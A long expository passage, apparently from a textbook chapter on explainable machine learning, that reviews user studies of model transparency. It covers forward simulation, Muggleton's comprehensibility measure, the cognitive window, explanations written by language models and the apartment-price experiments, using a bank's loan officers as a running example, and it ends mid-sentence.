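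They had no scores yet, so they assumed that any accuracy between 35% and 95% was equally likely, which gives a standard deviation of 17.3 points. With 50 people per group, they could expect to detect a difference of 8.6 points. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take almost 150 people per group, or almost 190 with a two-sided test, which also checks whether explanations make people's predictions worse.

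The standard deviation they assumed was too low for one group. Among participants whose shading was always in the right place, some did very well and others scored close to chance, so the standard deviation was 23.7 points. Partly for this reason, one of their main comparisons was inconclusive. Participants whose shading was 85% correct scored 6.6 points lower than those with perfect shading, but the 95% interval ran from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. A small pilot study would give a better estimate of the standard deviation than a guess.

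To claim that two explanations are equally good, a developer needs a study that rules out a difference large enough to matter, because finding no significant difference isn't enough. Baer and colleagues counted a loss of 10 percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 20 questions, as large enough. They could rule out a loss that large when the shading went from 70% to 55% correct, but not when it went from 100% to 85%.

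Several answers from the same person are not independent evidence. Suppose 20 loan officers answer 20 questions each and get 70% right. If the developer treats these as 400 independent answers, the 95% margin of error comes out at about 4.5 points. But if the officers' scores have a standard deviation of 17.3 points, the margin should be about 8 points. To account for this, Hase and Bansal repeatedly resampled their participants and test items, recalculated the result each time, and took the interval from the spread of the results. Resampling the items matters because a test may happen to contain easy questions. Other researchers use mixed-effects models, which estimate how much each participant differs from the average.

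A usable report for the bank might read: "Fifty loan officers predicted 20 balanced cases each. Their accuracy rose from 66% to 71% after they saw explanations, a change of 5 points (95% interval −1 to 11)." The interval includes zero, so the explanations may not have helped.

### Tests with people in 2026

Recent studies, mostly online, have tested many more people than Hase and Bansal did. These studies generally confirm that explanations do little to improve people's later, unaided predictions.

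Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested 335 people on three models that each used five attributes. One model predicted income from the same census data Hase and Bansal used, with LIME as the explanation. People who had learned from LIME's positive and negative weights later predicted 79.7% of outputs without them, compared with 68.4% for people who had never seen explanations. The difference of 11.3 points is almost exactly what Hase and Bansal found for LIME on tabular data, but it wasn't statistically significant. Only about one in seven participants was in the group without explanations, which left perhaps 16 people per model. Together, the two estimates make it more plausible that LIME helps with tabular data.

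Bin Rawshan and colleagues made six comparisons between people who had trained with explanations and people who had not, two for each model. Their detailed results show a significant difference in only one, for a model that rated wines. They overstate the overall result when they write in their summary that people who had trained with explanations significantly outperformed those who had not.

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) showed 236 participants 20 houses and the price a random forest predicted for each. Three of the four groups also saw explanations. Participants then predicted the model's price for another 20 houses without help. None of the groups that had seen explanations did significantly better than the group that had not.

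Baer and colleagues had no group without explanations, but their results suggest why average effects are so small. Mean accuracy was 69% when the shading was perfect, 62.5% when it was 85% correct, and close to guessing when it was 70% or 55% correct. Even with perfect shading, many people's accuracy was near 50%. An explanation may therefore help some readers a great deal and others not at all, and an average hides this difference.

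The best form of explanation also seems to depend on the model. In the study of 340 people in *Rules or Weights?*, those who learned from rules predicted 78.7% of a mushroom classifier's outputs with the rules on screen, but only 63.9% without them. Keeping the weights on screen made no significant difference to accuracy. With explanations on screen, rules did better than weights for the mushroom model (78.7% against 65.6%). For the wine model, people working from memory did better if they had learned from weights than from rules (72.3% against 63.9%). A loan officer who can keep a printed decision tree on the desk may be better off with rules, while one who has to remember the model might prefer weights.

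Newer evidence on people's own judgements is mixed. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simple program would classify restaurant reviews, after seeing 20 examples balanced between right and wrong outputs. Heatmaps made the program seem more predictable than bar charts did, although both displayed the same information and neither improved predictions. Adding random noise to the program made people's predictions worse, but they did not feel that the program had become less predictable.

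Unlike Hase and Bansal, Schuff and colleagues found that their questionnaire helped predict who would answer correctly. It asks people directly whether they feel able to predict the system, which is closer to the task than asking them to rate an explanation. But the association appeared only in a statistical model that also accounted for trust and other factors. The plain correlation between people's confidence and their accuracy was 0.05, which is close to zero. In the same statistical model, people who trusted the system more predicted it less accurately. A bank that chose between explanations by asking its loan officers how confident they felt could easily pick one that doesn't help them.

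## Testing whether people can learn the model's rule and use it

In a test of comprehensibility, participants study the rule a model has learned, put it away, and apply it to new cases. The test therefore needs a rule that people can read and learn. Forward simulation, where people predict a model's outputs, can be done with a black box, and a loan officer can predict many of a model's decisions from a rough pattern without knowing its rule. The comprehensibility test suits an officer who has to answer customers' questions without the printed decision tree at hand.

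### From readable rules to rules that people can learn

Demand for such rules predates deep learning. In *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, Michalski (1983) wanted learning programs to produce symbolic descriptions similar in meaning and structure to what a human expert might write after observing the same things. He said each component should be a single "chunk" of information that a reader can put directly into ordinary language. An experienced loan officer might have written the bank's two-question tree, so it does well by this standard, but a weight of −0.8 on the anonymous input V14 does not.

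A developer could check Michalski's demand just by reading the output. In 1988 the machine learning pioneer Donald Michie added a test of what the output does for people. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, describe Michie's three criteria as follows:

- **Weak:** the program's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- **Strong:** the program also states what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as rules.
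- **Ultra-strong:** the program also teaches this to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied only the training data.

A program can meet the strong criterion without helping people. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, mention early programs that learned decision trees for chess endgames. The trees were symbolic, but so complex that chess experts struggled to understand them.

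The ultra-strong criterion also sets a demanding baseline. If loan officers could work out the bank's rule by studying past records for an hour, they would learn nothing extra from a program that printed it.

### A definition with the audience built in

Muggleton and colleagues modelled their definition of comprehensibility on school reading tests, in which children read a passage and answer questions about it. For a program P and a population of people S:

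C(S, P) = the mean accuracy with which people from S, after briefly studying P and without seeing it again, use P to classify new material drawn at random from its domain

Because S is part of the definition, a program has no comprehensibility in general, only a value for each population.

They define two related measures. Inspection time, T(S, P), is the average time people from S spend studying P before they apply it. Textual complexity, Sz(P), is the total number of occurrences of predicate symbols (names of properties or relations), function symbols and variables in the program. Textual complexity depends only on the model, while the other two measures also depend on the reader.

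The bank's tree fits into one logical rule, in which X is the applicant and the two conditions stand for the cut-offs:

approve(X) if enough_income(X) and few_missed(X)

The rule has three predicate symbols and three occurrences of X, so its textual complexity is 6. Suppose four loan officers and four applicants study the rule and then classify ten new cases each:

| | Loan officers | Applicants |
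|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 10 | 10, 9, 9, 8 | 8, 7, 6, 5 |
| C(S, P) | 36/40 = 90% | 26/40 = 65% |
| Seconds spent studying | 20, 30, 30, 40 | 50, 60, 80, 90 |
| T(S, P) | 30 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Sz(P) | 6 | 6 |

A supplier who pooled the two groups would report about 78%, which isn't representative of either group. The applicants may have had trouble remembering the cut-offs of 30,000 and one, which are constants and so don't count towards textual complexity.

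*Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020) cites these definitions to rebut the claim that interpretability has no mathematical definition. C(S, P) is indeed precise, but it is an average test score, so a developer has to run the test and cannot calculate it from the program alone.

Kovalerchuk and colleagues also distinguish a model that is explainable to an expert from one that is explained. An expert may understand a rule and how to apply it, yet know of no reason in their field why it should work. For example, a loan officer could score 100% on a test of applying a rule that refuses everyone whose surname begins with K. Comprehensibility therefore doesn't measure whether people know why a rule should work.

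### What makes a rule hard to learn

Muggleton and colleagues used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules about how things are related. In their first experiment, they analysed the answers of 78 cognitive science students in Osnabrück who had taken a course in Prolog, a logic programming language. The students saw a family tree and the definitions of four relations, each called only "p". For example, p holds between X and Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y, which makes X a grandparent of Y. They were then asked seven questions about each relation.

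Some versions of the rules listed every combination of mothers and fathers, while others defined "parent" once, under a meaningless name, and reused it. The table gives each version's textual complexity, counted from the printed programs, and its mean score over all students, calculated from the published subgroup means.

| Relation | Complexity, all combinations listed | Complexity, "parent" defined once | Mean score out of 7 |
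|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 5.7 (81%) |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 5.9 (84%) |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 6.2 (89%) |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 4.2 (59%) |

Textual complexity did not predict these scores well. Students did best on great-grandparent, which had the longest program, and worst on ancestor, which had a fairly short one. The definition of ancestor refers to itself (a parent of an ancestor is also an ancestor), so a reader has to apply it repeatedly. But all the students saw the relations in the same order, so practice may have raised scores on the third relation and tiredness may have lowered them on the fourth.

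Defining "parent" a single time cut the great-grandparent program to a quarter of its size, but the benefit appeared only in the hardest version of the task and was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). In Lage and colleagues' alien experiments, naming a concept also shortened the rules, but it slowed people down.

Students usually scored higher when they could name the relation. For the grandparent relation, the 50 who named it correctly averaged 6.6 out of 7, and the 23 who gave a wrong name, such as "grandfather", averaged 5.0, so even they could apply much of the rule. Students with longer inspection times tended to score lower, which suggests that a long inspection is a sign of difficulty rather than careful study.

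The participants' background also mattered. In a pilot at Imperial College London, Muggleton and colleagues gave the material to 16 computer science students who knew Prolog well, and 13 of them solved each question correctly. The pilot was on paper, so it is only roughly comparable with the main experiment, which was online. The online version also showed the program again beside the first question, so its participants did not have to rely entirely on memory, although the definition of C(S, P) requires them to.

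### Applying a rule that people could not find

For the second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as invented chemistry. The relation now determined which reactions were "exothermic", and meaningless names replaced the family members. A program called Metagol learned the rules from a few positive and negative examples. The participants were 43 cognitive science undergraduates who knew Prolog, divided at random into two groups:

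1. The first group of 22 studied the same examples as Metagol, tried to write down the rule, and took a seven-question test. They then saw Metagol's rules and took a second, equivalent test.
2. The second group of 21 did an unrelated task, saw the rules straight away, and took only the second test.

Only one person in the first group found the correct rule, and Muggleton and colleagues left this person out of the scores. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 from the examples alone and 5.24 after seeing Metagol's rules. The second group averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

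The increase from 1.76 to 5.24 may overstate how much the rules helped, since the same people were taking a similar test for the second time. Comparing 1.76 with the second group's 4.33 avoids this problem and still shows a gain of 2.6 points, or 37 percentage points. The score of 1.76 is also suspiciously low. If the test followed the format of the first experiment, five questions had a yes-or-no answer, so guessing should give about 2.5. Some students presumably left questions unanswered, and part of the gain may come from the rules giving them a basis for answering.

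Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. The effect is large enough to make their claim believable, but only for students with some training in logic. The same Prolog rules might be useless to the bank's applicants.

### Why an explanation can make people worse

Ai and colleagues turned the comparison into a measure. The explanatory effect of a learned rule is the accuracy of people who studied an explanation of it, minus the accuracy of similar people who studied only examples:

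explanatory effect = C(with explanation) − C(examples only)

If loan officers classify 70% of new cases correctly after studying past decisions, and a similar group that also studied the rule classifies 60% correctly, the effect of the explanation is −10 percentage points, so it is harmful. This can happen if people remember only part of a long rule and follow that part instead of their own judgement.

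Ai and colleagues propose that a rule has to stay within two limits to help, which together they call a "cognitive window".

The first limit concerns learning. They picture a learner as someone searching through all the programs that could be the right one. Each line of a program follows one of m templates and has a head and up to j conditions, and each of these needs one of p predicate symbols. The number of possible programs with n lines is then:

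mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

With 4 templates, 2 predicate symbols and 2 conditions, there are 1,024 possible programs of two lines, about a million of four lines and about 34 billion of seven lines. Ai and colleagues expect the explanation to do harm if the number of possible programs exceeds what a population can handle.

The second limit is that applying the rule has to take less mental work than solving the problem with only the basic knowledge it requires. They estimate this work by adding up the symbols in every step a person would have to go through. A rule that saves no work should bring no benefit, even if it is easy to learn.

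### The Island Game

To test this, Ai and colleagues needed a game that people did not already play well. In three earlier trials with noughts and crosses, they found no consistent effect of explanations, probably because the adults knew the game and the schoolchildren found the explanations overwhelming. They therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, which has the same underlying structure. Players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

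Participants first chose moves in 15 positions, of which they could win five in one move, five in two and five in three. They then practised on nine positions and learned which move was right in each. Half also saw explanations, in words and pictures, from a strategy a program had learned. Finally, everyone chose moves in rotated and mirrored versions of the first 15 positions.

The main analysis covers 58 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 29 with explanations and 29 without. Ai and colleagues selected them from 90 because their first scores were close to the average, so they had room to improve or get worse.

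| Position | The learned strategy | Result with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Make the move that wins | No significant difference |
| Win in two moves | Make two threats at once while the opponent has none | Better than the group without explanations (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one threat, so that after the opponent's reply a double threat is possible | Performance fell after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

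This pattern fits the two limits. The rule saves no work when a win takes one move, but when it takes two, counting threats spares the player from imagining every reply. The full strategy for a three-move win has seven lines, but participants' written descriptions suggested that the online group could manage about two lines and a small group of students about four.

But Ai and colleagues estimated those limits from the same trial, so the trial can't independently confirm them. The evidence is also stronger for harm than for benefit. A strict correction for three kinds of position would require a p-value below 0.017, and only the harmful result meets that threshold. The student trial adds little evidence, since it mainly compared seven people with explanations to two without.

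Teaching a long rule in parts can bring it within people's limits. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people without a programming background to sort objects by weight using merge sort, a method that repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones. People understood sorting better if they learned to merge two lists first, and some rediscovered the strategy of dividing the problem into smaller ones. By the same logic, a bank with a long rule list might teach its officers the common cases before the exceptions.

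### Explanations written by language models

In the chemistry experiment, participants read Metagol's rules directly. For the game and sorting studies, experts had prepared templates to turn the learned rules into explanations, which takes work for every new subject. In September 2025 Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested whether large language models could take over. They wanted to teach people how to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test divides the possible faults as evenly as it can. If p is the share of possible faults in the smaller part, the test is expected to provide this much information, in bits:

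information = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

With eight suspect gates, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, a split of two and six gives 0.81, and a split of one and seven gives 0.54. Participants' scores were based on this measure, so a fairly good choice earned partial credit.

The explanations came from a series of programs:

1. A logic-learning system called Hopper learned the strategy as a set of Prolog programs.
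2. Two language models trained on code described the programs in plain English.
3. A reasoning model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, combined the descriptions into one explanation.
4. Three language models scored the results, and human experts checked the top quarter and chose which ones to use.

The experts' check was necessary. For one of the three lessons, other high-scoring explanations ignored the structure of the circuit and were therefore wrong.

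Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people through Prolific and analysed the results of 144. Of these, 40 learned only from practice with feedback, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts instead. After three lessons on circuits, everyone chose tests in 15 new problems. Five were about circuits, five about blocked water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works well for all three kinds of problem.

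The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41), so neither the expert-written explanations nor the language models' had a demonstrable overall benefit. Ai and colleagues found a benefit only among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. In this subgroup, readers of the expert explanations did better on circuits than both people who had practised alone (p = 0.046) and readers of the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and its groups averaged fewer than 20 people, so the result is best treated as a hypothesis for another trial.

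The trial also doesn't rule out a modest benefit from the language models' explanations. With groups of 40 and 62, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly half a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may give better explanations.

More worryingly, the language models acting as judges scored the automatically written explanations higher than templates from the earlier game and sorting studies, although those templates had helped people learn. Ai and colleagues think the judges rewarded detail and structure and did not penalise length, whereas the experts had kept to the central rule. That would fit the idea of a cognitive window, but the explanations differed in more than length. A trial could isolate the effect of length by comparing a language model's full explanation with the same model's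 one-sentence version.

People may learn more from producing an explanation than from reading one, according to research cited in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (2026). In the chemistry experiment, students who first tried to write the rule themselves later scored 5.24, compared with 4.33 for the others, but this difference could be due to chance. A bank could easily try this by asking half its loan officers to write out the lending rule in their own words before the test.

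## Checking whether transparency helps people decide

A loan officer who can predict a model's output, or apply its rule from memory, may still make no better decisions with the model than without it. To decide well, the officer has to follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Knowing how the model works doesn't guarantee that the officer can tell whether it is right about a particular applicant.

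*From Text to Trust* (2025) measures the two kinds of failure separately. Underreliance is the share of the model's correct outputs that a person rejects, and overreliance is the share of its wrong outputs that the person accepts. For a yes-or-no decision, if the model is right in a share a of cases, then:

accuracy = a × (1 − underreliance) + (1 − a) × (1 − overreliance)

Suppose the bank's model is right for 80 of 100 applicants. An officer who can simulate it perfectly but always agrees with it is also right 80 times. A colleague who cannot simulate it but rejects 10 of its 20 wrong outputs and only 4 of its 80 correct ones is right 86 times.

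### The apartment-price experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people could predict a model's output, follow its predictions and correct its mistakes in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and preregistered their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model.

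The first experiment had 1,250 participants. One of the five groups had no model. Each of the others saw a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, shown either with its coefficients or as a black box. Everyone could see all eight features of each apartment. The two models' predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were the same for every apartment but one, so differences between the groups came almost entirely from how the model was presented.

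Participants with a model went through these steps:

1. For ten practice apartments, they saw the model's prediction, estimated the price and then learned the actual price.
2. For each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict.
3. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

The simulation error is the distance between the guess in step 2 and the model's prediction. The deviation is the distance between the estimate in step 3 and the model's prediction. The first ten test apartments were ordinary, and the model was more accurate than the participants on them, so a small deviation was usually good. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms and the model overpriced them, so a large deviation was good.

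The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused participants.

| Ability | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Best with the clear two-feature model, worst with the clear eight-feature model (both p < 0.001) | Same result (both p < 0.001) |
| Following it on ordinary apartments | No significant difference between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5) | Same result (p = 0.63) |
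| Correcting it on a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment | People shown coefficients corrected it by about $37,000 less (p = 0.003) | People shown coefficients corrected it by about $7,000 less, at a tenth of the prices (p < 0.001) |

The dollar differences are calculated from the published variance tables. The test statistics for the first experiment also imply that simulation errors with the clear two-feature model were about 0.9 standard deviations below the average of the other groups, while errors with the clear eight-feature model were about 0.6 standard deviations above it. Showing all eight coefficients therefore did not help people simulate the model.

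The result on following the model is less clear than it looks, because the planned comparison changed both the number of features and the visibility of the coefficients, and the first experiment was designed to detect a difference of $50,000 or more. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues separate the two factors in the appendix. Together with their other tests, those results imply that people shown coefficients strayed slightly further from the model in the first experiment (p = 0.016) but gave its advice more weight in the third (p = 0.001). Transparency therefore had no consistent effect on whether people followed good predictions.

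Having a model at all made much more difference. On the ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model were more accurate than people without one, though they would have done even better by copying its predictions.

### Why the model overprices extra bathrooms

The two-feature model is short enough to check by hand:

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

The model predicts $840,000 for a one-bedroom, one-bathroom apartment of 750 square feet, which sold for $849,000. It predicts $1,190,000 for a one-bedroom apartment of the same size with two bathrooms, which sold for $649,000.

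The three-bathroom apartment was invented for the experiment. It has 726 square feet, so the model predicts 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000. With one bathroom, it would predict $816,000. Few buyers would pay an extra $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a home with one bedroom.

Extra bathrooms presumably come with extra bedrooms in most apartments, so the $350,000 weight reflects more than the value of a bathroom. The eight-feature model includes bedrooms but still predicts about $1,476,000. It adds up a separate contribution for each feature, so it cannot lower the value of a bathroom when an apartment has only one bedroom.

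Showing the coefficients did a small amount of harm. The $37,000 difference is about 2.5% of the predicted price, and the $7,000 difference in the second experiment is under 5%. The evidence was mixed for the real two-bathroom apartment. People shown the coefficients did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction, but their estimates were further from the actual price.

The coefficients were very useful to the researchers themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the odd apartments after seeing in the formula how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. An auditor at the bank could find errors in the same way before anyone used the model, even if the formula didn't help a loan officer with an unusual applicant.

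### Too much information, or too convincing a formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, where people busy with the coefficients might not notice the strange combination of rooms. They also suspected anchoring, where a number people have just seen pulls their next estimate towards it. In the first two experiments, participants estimated the price while their guess of the model's prediction was still on screen. Those who could see the formula tended to guess the prediction well, so for the odd apartments their guess was far too high a price.

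In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who changes their estimate from $1.0 million to $1.2 million after seeing a prediction of $1.4 million has moved half of the way to the prediction, so they gave the advice a weight of 0.5. Participants did not give significantly more weight to the clear two-feature model than to the eight-feature black box (p = 0.2), and relabelling the black box as a "human expert" made no significant difference.

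This time, people shown coefficients corrected the model's prediction for the three-bathroom apartment about as well as people who weren't shown them (p = 0.85). Guessing first may have made them look at the apartment itself. But the third experiment also had only three practice apartments and no longer asked people to guess the model's prediction, and either change could have contributed.

The fourth experiment was a more direct test. In it, 800 people saw the two-feature model, with or without coefficients, and were not asked to guess its prediction. For two odd apartments, half of them also saw a red message warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. One was the three-bathroom apartment from before, and the other had three bathrooms in only 350 square feet.

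Without the warning, people shown coefficients again corrected the model less on both apartments (p < 0.001). The harm therefore doesn't depend on people anchoring on their own guess of the model's output. With the warning, both groups corrected the model more. The difference disappeared on the larger apartment (p = 0.996). On the smaller one, it fell by about half and was no longer significant (p = 0.1).

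These results fit the overload explanation, but the two-feature formula has only three numbers to take in, and nobody measured where participants were looking. The formula may instead have made a bad prediction seem justified, since $1.5 million looks less absurd to someone who can see that three bathrooms add $1.05 million of it. A warning would help in either case, but asking participants afterwards how many bathrooms the apartment had would help to tell the two explanations apart.

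The experiments show that displaying a model's formula by default can make people slightly worse at catching its mistakes. They covered only laypeople, linear models and one kind of error, so a trained loan officer with a decision tree might do better. The results don't justify secrecy, because the same overpricing would have been harder to discover in a black box. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own judgement first and showing the formula only on request. A bank could try all three with its loan officers before changing the model.

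### Decision studies from 2025 and 2026

Showing people which concepts a model detected in a case may help them more than showing them its weights. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) studied models that work in two stages. A neural network first detects which of six concepts are present, such as "time pressure" in an email or a "striped chest" on a bird. A logistic regression then uses the six results to make a prediction. Only the second stage is transparent, because nobody can follow how the network detects the concepts.

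In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. The model classified eight of each participant's ten items correctly.

| Support | Emails: correct | Sparrows: correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

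The three kinds of AI support did not differ significantly in either study. But on emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts relied on it too much less often. They were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.047). A reader can compare a concept such as "time pressure" directly with the email, which may be why the concepts drew attention to the email, whereas the apartment coefficients apparently drew attention away from the apartment.

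Bogani and colleagues also report that participants did better on the sparrows with interactive concepts than with the prediction alone, 86% to 79%. That result excludes the 35% of the interactive group who never changed a concept. Those who remained may have been more motivated, though the same exclusion made no difference for the emails.

Transparency has also done little to persuade people to use a model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals. Some saw the curves of an additive model, and the others knew only that a model was available. Among those who had to choose whether to use the model, 64% of people who saw the curves used it, compared with 60% of those who didn't (p = 0.72). Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes had a much larger effect, raising use from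 51% to 74%.

People who saw the curves had an average error of 109 bikes, compared with 116 for the rest, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.09). Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect such a small effect reliably. They showed the curves only once, before the predictions began, so the study provides little evidence about an officer who can consult a model all day.

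An explanation can improve a decision only if it gives people information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments from this angle. All three kinds of explanation helped people spot deceptive texts, but explanations added little to what readers could see for themselves when judging whether a text was positive or negative. By this reasoning, the bank should first find out which mistakes its officers make without explanations, and then choose explanations that address them.

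### When users understand a black box just as well

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared how well people understood transparent models and black boxes. In one study, 168 people who worked in school education used models that predicted whether a student would fail. In the other, 168 people who worked in the property business used models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000.

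Each participant used one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, a random forest. Some saw the forest with SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a single prediction into contributions from each input. Every participant predicted each model's output for one student or house, then named the feature that had the most influence on the model's predictions overall.

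On the first task, Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes in either study (p = 0.3 in both). The table shows how many people chose what appears to be the right answer on the second task.

| Model | Students: chose first-year grade | Houses: chose the house's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 65 of 83 (78%) | 20 of 76 (26%) |
| Linear regression | 72 of 77 (94%) | 71 of 84 (85%) |
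| Random forest | 60 of 69 (87%) | 45 of 72 (63%) |
| Random forest with SHAP | 87 of 91 (96%) | 75 of 88 (85%) |

People did worst with the tree, largely because many picked the question at the top or one near the bottom. The paper again reports no significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes (p = 0.09 and 0.11), although the forest's lead in the counts for houses is larger than one would expect from that test. Participants also rated the interpretable models as more confusing.

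These results suggest that a tree diagram or a formula doesn't automatically help users. They are weaker evidence that the black boxes were understandable. Participants saw a ranking of feature importance whichever model they used, so the second task mainly tested whether they would read the answer off that ranking and ignore the distractions. The first task had only one yes-or-no question per model, which people who know schools or houses can often answer without understanding the model. The study also didn't ask anyone to overrule a wrong prediction.

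### Rudin's case and Krishnan's doubt

Rudin would probably not accept that a forest with SHAP is as good as a transparent model, however well people predict its output. She argues that the explanation may be unfaithful to what the model calculates, as with the journalists' model of COMPAS, and that an explanation can also leave out too much. In one of her examples, the highlighted parts of an image look almost the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The highlighting shows which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

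She adds that a black box with an explanation gives the developer two models to troubleshoot. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes an example. Its developers found that the obvious way of reading LIME's output from the software reversed every explanation, so a factor that had raised a prediction appeared to have lowered it. They caught the error during development and added an automatic check, but a bank that missed it would have given applicants reversed explanations.

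Rudin's argument about outside information is closer to the loan officer's problem. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. With a transparent model, a judge could see that the factor was missing and allow for it. The apartment experiments support only part of this argument. People shown the formula could see that it ignored the number of bedrooms, but they corrected for this less than people who weren't shown the formula.

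The philosopher Maya Krishnan raises a more general doubt in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. Those problems often have solutions that don't require understanding how the algorithm works, and treating opacity as the problem makes such solutions easy to overlook. For example, to find out whether its model disadvantages recent immigrants, the bank has to compare how immigrants and other applicants fare, which it can do just as well with a black box.

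Krishnan's point fits the evidence on decisions, where warnings and the freedom to adjust a prediction had clearer effects than transparency. It is less convincing for errors that nobody has thought to look for. A test on past sales would probably include very few one-bedroom apartments with three bathrooms, so it could miss a problem that anyone who reads the weight of $350,000 can suspect. The chance to notice such errors is perhaps the best reason to prefer a transparent model for high-stakes decisions, but it depends on someone having the time and the duty to inspect the model.

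### What transparency costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. She therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

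How often this rule would apply depends on the data. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a comparison on nearly 100 data sets, in which using a more explainable model led to no loss of accuracy in almost 70% of cases and some loss in the rest.

The loss in performance from choosing an interpretable model also depends on which models count as interpretable. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven data sets by their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The best black box beat the better of logistic regression and a decision tree on all seven, by 0.015 to 0.19. XNNTab, a neural network that its developers classify as fully interpretable, came within 0.02 of the best black box on six data sets and within 0.064 on the seventh. But a reader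 could not work through that network by hand as they could a small decision tree.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) also reports a small loss of accuracy for models that are only partly transparent. On 55 data sets, its models averaged about 82.8% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for the best version of the black box they were based on. A reader can see how much weight each past case had in a prediction, but a neural network still determines which cases count as similar.

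Additive models can be fully readable, but they do worst where the effect of one input depends on several others. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes this loss of accuracy but says they remain competitive on many tabular datasets, especially small ones. The overpriced bathrooms are a simple example. Adding a term for the number of bathrooms beyond the number of bedrooms could avoid the problem and keep the model easy to read.

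*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* provides some evidence against Rudin's position. Its black box reached an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so the black box would rank about 17 more of every 1,000 such pairs correctly. Whether that is worth giving up a readable model depends on how harmful a mistake would be and on whether anyone would read the model.

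Bell and colleagues found that the gap between black boxes and interpretable models can also depend on the measure. For both students and houses, the best black box was 89% accurate and the best interpretable model 88%. They also assumed that tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, and measured what share of the houses in each model's top quarter were really above the price threshold. This share was 85% for the best black box and 78% for the best interpretable model. That gap may be too large, because about a quarter of all houses were above the threshold, so this share should nearly equal the share of all expensive houses that the model found. The latter was 77% for the black box and 74% for the interpretable model. The random forest that participants used was not the best black box, and for students it was less precise than a logistic regression that nobody tested with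 users.

A developer can also set the price of simplicity explicitly. Rudin describes algorithms that look for the model with the lowest value of:

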